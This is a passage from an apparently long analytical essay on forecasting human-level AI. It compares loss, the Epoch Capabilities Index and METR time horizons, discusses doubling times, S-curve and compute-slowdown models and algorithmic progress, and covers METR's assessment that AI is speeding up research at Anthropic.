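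In the same data, loss hardly changed over a long period while ability improved. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens may distort the comparison slightly, but GPT-5.2 was clearly far more capable.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after its first stage of training. Loss does not capture the second stage, reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan's examples compare loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale combining many benchmark scores.

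| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 12 points below o3. The differences are smaller among Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

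The comparison partly supports premise 4 and partly weakens it. Capability did follow once models had reached a loss of about 0.9, but OpenAI took two years, from GPT-4 to o3, to learn how to get that much capability out of them. That is short compared with the decades sceptics once expected, but long compared with the doubling time of compute, which is under six months. The gain also came from new training methods that the growth of compute did not predict. Ord adds that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, so an index built from benchmarks may exaggerate how much models have improved at everything else.

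In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much of the progress in open-weight models does not show up as lower loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and measured the loss of each one's base model on text and code written after the models were trained. He then fitted a formula that predicts ECI score from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent (95 per cent interval 35 to 75) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall.

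Nineteen models is a small sample, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including any tendency to train for the benchmarks. The result held when he measured loss on web text instead of code, which makes it less likely that a shift towards training on code explains it.

If the rate is roughly right, any loss a forecaster picks as human level will become outdated, because a model released in July 2026 would score about 10 points higher than one released in January 2025 with the same loss.

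## Extrapolating measured capability

A forecaster can extrapolate capability directly by testing each new model, fitting a curve to the results over time, and extending the curve. This avoids having to convert compute or loss into capability. The forecaster doesn't need to know which scale is enough for human-level AI (premise 3) or how quickly researchers learn to use that scale (premise 4), because the results already include gains from larger networks, better training and better tools. The forecaster must still assume that the trend will continue and that some point on it corresponds to human level.

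Most forecasts of this kind use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. The Transformer article *Against the METR graph* quotes the team behind the scenario *AI 2027* calling this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs."

### How METR measures a time horizon

The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. How long the AI takes doesn't count.

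METR writes software tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, along with a program that scores the answers. It then pays software engineers to attempt each task, usually collecting about four timed attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR could not get a valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

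Each AI then attempts every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which relates the AI's probability of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. α measures the AI's ability, and β measures how much harder longer tasks are, since each doubling of the length lowers the log-odds by β. The time horizon is the length at which the right side is zero:

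time horizon = 2^(α/β)

Suppose an AI has an α of 3 and a β of 0.5, with t in minutes. Its time horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. By the same formula, it completes a 16-minute task 73 per cent of the time and a 128-minute task 38 per cent of the time.

METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For the AI in the example, this is only 9.4 minutes, because raising the chance of success from 50 to 80 per cent requires halving the task length 2.8 times. An AI with a one-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable on one-hour tasks.

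The measure has needed longer tasks as models have improved. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a 3.3-fold increase each year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) adds that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of 4 minutes. The original paper put the time horizon of o3, released in April 2025, at about 110 minutes.

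By November 2026 growth was clearly faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The best public model could do tasks of about an hour in March 2025, and the best now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR changed the tasks, so the two levels do not belong to a single series.

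A model's time horizon is much less certain than the rate at which time horizons grow. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological-anchors report and now works at METR, explains why in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of the tasks, and the lengths of the few long ones that remained were often guesses.

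In late November the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the recorded times humans took to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the growth rate would stay the same because the error would affect every horizon equally. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they should and change the growth rate.

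Cotra's forecast shows how noisy the record is. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60 per cent chance of between 15 and 40. By March the result for Opus 4.6 had convinced Cotra that this was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January median, but it was measured on the harder tasks, and the same models may have scored higher on the old ones.

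All these figures are for tasks that a program can score. METR's November update also included tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but nobody has a doubling time for that improvement.

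### Exponential in hours, linear in points

By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen linearly rather than exponentially, by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. The linear trend fitted well until the summer of 2026, but Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored above it.

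The two measures describe the same models, and they can be put side by side.

| Model | Release date | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147 | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the index rose by 29 points while the time horizon grew 180-fold. That is 7.5 doublings, so each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4 points. At this rate, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 3.3 months, and 6 points a year to a doubling every 7.7 months. These are close to METR's two doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months, so the linear trend in the index and the exponential trend in the time horizon describe the same progress in different units.

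In METR's formula, if β is the same for every AI, the logarithm of the time horizon is proportional to the ability α, so α rises linearly when the horizon doubles at a steady pace. The horizon grows exponentially because METR calculates it by raising 2 to the power of a number that grows linearly. To check how closely ability tracks the logarithm of the horizon, Nguyen and Fithian estimated abilities with a more flexible model and rescaled them to fit METR's chart. The abilities accounted for 99.6 per cent of the variation in the logarithms of METR's horizons.

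Measuring capability in a third unit, the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, gives a third shape. If β is again 0.5 and the horizon doubles repeatedly from 7.5 minutes to 8 hours, the chance of completing a one-hour task rises from 18 per cent to 27, 38, 50, 62, 73 and 82. The gains grow at first and then shrink, so a chart of these success rates would show an S-shaped curve that appears to be levelling off.

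A forecaster who extends the index by 14 points a year and converts the result into hours gets nearly the same date as one who extends the horizon by doublings. But the unit matters when people draw conclusions from the shape of the curve alone. They may expect explosive effects when they hear that capability is growing exponentially, and gradual effects when they hear that it gains 14 points a year, but neither conclusion follows from the data.

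### What would make one unit better than another

Epoch AI's index can combine very different kinds of tests and is good for ranking models, but its points have no meaning outside the index. Epoch AI set the scale by arbitrarily assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. The main advantage of the time horizon is that it is measured in hours of human work, which anyone can understand, but this advantage holds only if the length of a task is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI.

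Nguyen and Fithian propose several checks for any unit of this kind. The tasks should represent the work we care about, and a single number should be enough to describe how hard each one is. The outside measure, here human time, should mean the same thing for every task and predict which tasks the AI fails. Equal steps on the scale should be equally difficult wherever they occur.

They tested the last two on METR's 228 tasks. The time a task takes a person predicts its difficulty for AI well overall, but tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress in the GPT-4 era may have come from crossing this range, which required little improvement in capability.

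This finding complicates extrapolation, because METR's data only cover tasks of up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If month-long tasks are barely harder for an AI than week-long ones, the horizon will jump from a week to a month without any unusual gain in ability. If they are much harder, the horizon will stall even if models keep improving as fast as before.

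For other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans may be the wrong measure. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this time had little correlation with AI success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A forecaster interested in the economy might prefer to measure the value of the work AI can do, since equal steps on that scale would at least be worth equal amounts, but no such series goes back far enough to extrapolate.

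### A working month and a working year

A person works about 167 hours in a month and 2,000 in a year. From a horizon of 27 hours, the time needed to reach a target of H hours is

months = doubling time × log₂(H ÷ 27)

A working month is 6.2 times the current horizon, or 2.6 doublings away. A working year is 74 times, or 6.2 doublings away. Counting from November 2026 gives these dates.

| Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
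|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 9 months, September 2027 | 18 months, mid-2028 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months, autumn 2028 | 43 months, mid-2030 |

An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting level equals 1.2 doublings, which moves every date by 4 months at the faster rate and 8 at the slower one. The choice of doubling time matters much more for the working year, moving its date by 21 months. The seven-month rate covers a longer period, but it averages over several years in which models worked quite differently. The 3.6-month rate describes current models but has been tested over less time.

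The dates also depend on accepting a 50 per cent success rate. With a β of 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon reaches any given length 2.8 doublings after the 50 per cent horizon does, which adds 10 months at the faster rate and 19 at the slower one. The delay for 99 per cent reliability is 9.2 doublings, or three to five years. Few employers would give a year-long project to someone with an even chance of finishing it. But an AI may not need to be reliable if it can be run ten times and a program can pick out the successful attempt.

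### Why neither length is human level

METR bases the length of each task on how long people took when they succeeded, and discards their failed attempts. Its time horizons therefore compare AIs that are allowed to fail half the time with people's successful attempts alone. For this reason, people do not have a time horizon of a month or a year on METR's scale. When ErnestScribbler took the failed human attempts into account, the AIs' estimated horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent, because some tasks were harder for people than their recorded lengths implied.

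AI can also reach human level on one kind of work without reaching either target. Kinniment and colleagues find that models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding and optimisation tasks, yet the longest horizon is still 27 hours. Conversely, an AI could exceed a 2,000-hour horizon on automatically scored software tasks and still be unable to do most mental work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

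A year of someone's work also differs from a single task that takes a year. Most of it is a series of short tasks, and the hard parts are choosing which to do next, remembering what happened months earlier, and noticing when the original plan was a mistake. METR's tasks, by contrast, come with written instructions and fixed scoring. An AI with a time horizon of a few days might do some jobs well, and one with a horizon of a year might still fail at others in the first week.

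The best direct evidence comes from ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that had the highest ECI scores in the world.

The definition of human level can change the forecast date by more than any dispute about doubling times. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues also argue that if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, planners who assume that human-level AI is far away should revisit that assumption.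 On the table's dates, AI would reach that point between 2027 and 2028.

### What if compute slows down?

The dates assume that whatever has been lengthening the time horizon will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the main cause is growth in compute, and that if this growth slowed, growth in the time horizon would slow in proportion.

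Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by A, the gain from better algorithms:

Y = F(A × C)

They make almost no assumptions about the function F. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) × E^λ

E is the compute that developers use for experiments, and λ and b are positive constants. More experiments bring faster progress. Because b is positive, ideas get harder to find, so the percentage growth of A slows as A increases unless E grows too. When E grows at a steady rate, A's growth rate soon settles at λ/b times that rate.

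The rest is calculus. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent and algorithms stay the same. Then

growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the natural logarithm. If training and experiments both grow in step with total research compute, the growth of A can be replaced by λ/b times the growth of compute:

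growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/b) × growth of compute

Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates, so by the equation ε was roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within a family share nearly the same methods and differ mainly in compute, so A is fixed. If ε is constant, plotting the horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give each family a straight line with the same slope. A shared slope accounted for 90.6 per cent of the variation, and 94.9 per cent when they used the Chinchilla formula to correct for models whose training was far from compute-optimal.

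The slope, and so the value of ε, was 0.454. At that rate, doubling the time horizon through training compute alone takes 4.6 times as much of it. The simple model in the previous section, in which errors fall only as fast as the avoidable loss, would require 49 times as much.

The test is suggestive at best, because it covers only two families and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. The line also bends slightly at the top. When they allowed ε to fall as compute grew, the fit improved to 97.2 per cent and the forecast delays became longer.

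Rearranging the equation for the growth of Y gives an estimate of algorithmic progress:

growth of A = (growth of Y ÷ ε) − growth of C

Whitfill and colleagues get 1.265, which means better methods multiplied effective compute by about 3.5 a year. A seven-month doubling time makes the first term about 2.6, so algorithms account for roughly half the growth in effective compute, and training compute accounts for the rest. The 3.5-fold estimate is a little above the 2.8-fold yearly gain implied by compute requirements halving every eight months. It has the advantage of including later stages of training, which loss leaves out, but its 95 per cent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

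The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which compute growth stays at about its past rate until roughly 2028 and then slows. A one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder targets are delayed longer because more of the remaining doublings fall in the slow period. In the version where ε declines, a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

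Growth has since sped up, which changes which targets the projected slowdown could delay. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon reaches a working month in 2027, before the slowdown starts. At the start of 2028, it would still be several doublings short of a working year.

The recent speed-up is also hard to explain with the model. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate. If they still did, a horizon growing tenfold a year would require research compute to grow about tenfold a year. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, grew only about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its planned spending on compute tripled in 2026. Newer chips do more computation per watt and per dollar, but not nearly enough to make up the difference. Either each increase in compute now lengthens the horizon more than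 it used to, or algorithms are improving faster than the compute spent on experiments can explain.

The model excludes the second possibility. In its main version, only compute drives algorithmic progress, so AI that does research cannot speed up the arrival of better AI unless developers also have more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. In an appendix they add human researchers to the model, and halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the time horizon by 45 per cent instead of 50. But they assume that the number of researchers grows 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems count as researchers, the number could grow much faster, and progress would depend less on compute.

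AI may already be speeding up AI research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI doing research probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders can't check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If METR is right, the forecast delays are too long while the effect lasts.

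### Has the curve begun to level off?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, which three University of Pennsylvania researchers published on 4 February 2026, challenges the exponential trend more directly. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and found that the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, was on 6 June 2025.

The formula for such a curve shows why its early part is so hard to tell from an exponential:

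Y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, t₀ is the inflection point and r sets the speed. Long before t₀ the exponential term in the denominator is far larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and Y is close to K × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is plain exponential growth. The table compares the two as percentages of the ceiling, with time in units of the early doubling time.

| Time from the inflection point | Exponential | S-curve |
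|---|---|---|
| 4 doubling times before | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| 3 before | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| 2 before | 25% | 20% |
| 1 before | 50% | 33% |
| At the inflection point | 100% | 50% |
| 1 after | 200% | 67% |
| 2 after | 400% | 80% |

Three doubling times before the inflection point, the S-curve is only 11 per cent lower than the exponential. At the inflection point it is half as high, a difference within the possible error in METR's horizons.

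The S-curve fit the data better, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the researchers measured errors in the horizon itself, while METR fitted its curve to the logarithm. When errors are measured in minutes, missing GPT-4's four-minute horizon completely adds 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a 10 per cent miss on a two-hour horizon adds 144. The last few models therefore determine the fit. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling counts equally, so the early models matter as much as the late ones. The researchers acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable. The choice of scale strongly affects which curve appears to describe the models, though it doesn't affect their ranking.

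New data soon contradicted the simple S-curve. An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The best models of spring 2025 had horizons of about two hours, so an inflection in June 2025 implies a ceiling of around four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the day after the paper came out. Even the lower end of the interval for its horizon, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. By November the best models had reached 27 hours.

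The researchers' second model is more interesting, because it gives a reason for the slowdown. It treats capability as a product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base and reasoning each follow an S-curve. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, so one technology can level off without the total appearing to slow if another is growing quickly at the time. A long series of overlapping S-curves would look like a single exponential as long as new ones kept appearing. On this view, METR's trend reflects past breakthroughs, and extending it assumes that more will follow.

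The fitted model puts the inflection point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning on 6 June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. The measured horizon has since risen above both the S-curve and the original exponential. Cotra had extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5 and expected a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The best models passed that in November, with a doubling time half as long as the one METR first measured.

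The researchers had said they were trying to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not offer their own forecast as a rigorous alternative. Their general point still holds even though both dates were wrong, because an S-curve with a higher ceiling would fit the new data as well as the old curve fitted the data up to 2025. If the time horizon were going to level off at 2,000 hours, the inflection point would be at 1,000 hours, more than five doublings away. At 27 hours, such a curve would be only 1.4 per cent below an exponential, and METR would need measurements many times more precise to detect the difference.

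## When the growth rate itself rises

If the growth rate rises after a forecaster has measured it, the forecast date will be too late. For example, the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall several times faster in 2026. Whether a forecaster should adopt the new rate depends on what caused it. Some causes can happen only once, but AI that speeds up AI research could keep raising the rate.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

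A forecast based on training compute alone can give too late a date for human-level AI, even if compute grows as expected, because developers also find better methods and data that let them reach the same performance with less compute. This algorithmic progress makes effective compute grow faster than training compute.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute required for language modelling halves about every eight months, the figure used in earlier sections. They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which a parameter or a token counts for more in a later model than in an earlier one. Their 95 per cent interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months.

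A different method gives much larger gains. It finds the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given benchmark score, then measures how fast that minimum falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on the method of averaging across scores. These are gains from catching up, since a developer who follows others can train on text that a leading model wrote and already knows that the score is achievable. Reasoning models also get part of their scores from extra computation when they answer, which doesn't count as training compute. A company at the frontier has nobody to copy, so its own gains are probably smaller.

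The table adds each estimate to training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | 4.6 years |
| Halving every 14 months | × 1.8 | 3.3 years |
| Halving every 8 months | × 2.8 | 2.7 years |
| Halving every 5 months | × 5.3 | 2.2 years |
| Catching up, low estimate | × 16 | 1.6 years |
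| Catching up, high estimate | × 60 | 1.2 years |

### Gains that depend on scale

Each row of the table assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Two sets of experiments give reasons to doubt this.

Patel and Han took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. Because the training text varied, comparing the models' loss on one fixed text would have been unfair, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, models trained on the newest data matched the score of those trained on the oldest with a twelfth of the compute. The newest recipe reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 compared with the oldest. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced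 the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That rate is near the slow end of the interval Ho and colleagues found.

But Grok 4 used 50 million times as much compute as these models, and Patel and Han expect both numbers to change with scale. A small network has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any remotely useful text. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works less well than using a bigger collection of lower quality. By contrast, the small models probably understate the gain from better recipes, because much research on model design has gone into preventing large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory, and small runs would have worked without it.

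*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem over a longer period. Earlier estimates implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and added published estimates for the others, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

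Suppose the avoidable loss falls as C^(−0.15) with an old method and as C^(−0.18) with a new one, and the two losses are equal at some small scale. A researcher who tested the new method only at that scale would find no gain. But if C is measured in multiples of that scale, the old method needs C^1.2 to match what the new one does with C, so the new method saves a factor of C^0.2. The saving is 6-fold at 10,000 times the starting scale and 40-fold at 100 million times.

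This makes forecasts harder in two ways. Experiments on small models can miss the gains that matter most at the frontier. And if part of algorithmic progress comes from running methods at ever larger scales, it will slow when compute growth slows, so the two growth rates are not independent.

### The break in OpenAI's loss

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5 with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

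GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in March 2023. If the loss had kept falling at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, OpenAI would have reached 0.76 at the start of 2030, but it got there in 2026. A further fall of 0.06, to 0.70, would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

Scaling laws make the break more surprising, because they imply that loss should fall a little more slowly each year if effective compute grows at a constant rate. By the formula in the earlier section, for loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute must grow about 7.1 times as fast. If effective compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would have to start growing about 40,000-fold a year. More likely, the compute and methods OpenAI put into the first stage of training had hardly been improving before 2026.

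The pseudonymous commenter gw makes the case for this in *gw's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training. Then a model code-named Spud arrived in about March 2026, close to the break. Greg Brockman described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and used spare computing power for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but calls it the explanation that any alternative would have to improve on.

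The long-run average fits this account. From GPT-4 to the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year, which is twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one. If two years of delayed improvements arrived together, the rate should fall back toward the average once OpenAI has caught up.

AI may also have helped OpenAI's researchers find better methods, but the AI's contribution can't be separated from theirs using the loss series. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says it could conceivably see a rush of fundamental advances in the first stage of training as soon as 2027, so it apparently expects the larger effect to come later.

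Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The sample is also OpenAI's own code, and developers have been training on more code, which could lower the loss on code more than on other text. Ivanov's results on open-weight models hardly depended on the choice of text, which gives the general method some support, but he did not test OpenAI's models or look for the break in the curve. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, but this is a less likely explanation because the change came with GPT-4o in 2024, long before the loss began to fall quickly.

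### Anthropic's loss and the capability scores

Anthropic published its loss curve on 4 December 2026, which gives a partial check. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, possibly in part because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's had kept falling. This is what we would expect from gw's explanation, since a company that had not fallen behind had less to catch up on. But the apparent speed-up at Anthropic also suggests that OpenAI's delayed improvements were not the only cause. The two companies measured loss on different text, so the sizes of the breaks are not directly comparable.

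Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index changed direction when OpenAI's loss did. In a research note on 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. Benchmarks let models write many tokens, so a model that uses them better can score higher even if its loss hardly changes.

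If this is right, OpenAI's capability scores rose from 2024 to 2025 mainly because its models learned to reason at length, and lower loss has accounted for part of the progress in 2026. Two sources of progress, each of which changed sharply, could then add up to a fairly steady trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes get less review than its reports. It would mean that a forecaster who follows only loss can miss a change in capability, and that capability scores can stay on trend while their causes change.

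### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Stronger evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

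METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing on this and other evidence, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to 1.7 times its old level. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain and thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

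The result depends on which models the comparison includes. When METR added models from all developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than others do. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in scores with the large model Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old pace of growth. The unreleased models make that harder to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong commenter redraws METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos and a line afterwards that is 1.63 times as steep as before. An extrapolation should not treat the jump as a lasting increase in the growth rate.

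Readers cannot settle the question themselves because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's estimates were close to METR's. In a document it published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of that document gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true value above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR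 agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The size of the effect surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An extrapolation that assumed no effect from AI would have left out even this smaller speed-up.

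### Did reinforcement learning reach Anthropic late?

Anthropic's faster progress has a simpler explanation. A late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) compares the records of Anthropic and OpenAI on the public version of the index. The best scores in the industry began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but this was almost entirely due to OpenAI. The slope of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025.

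Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's rate of progress on top of the increase from reasoning models, that rate should have ended up about four times as high as at the start. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credits coding assistants with the 2024 increase, because they weren't good enough yet.

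This would also help explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when it included every developer. OpenAI's models had already sped up during the earlier period, so the comparison started from a faster rate.

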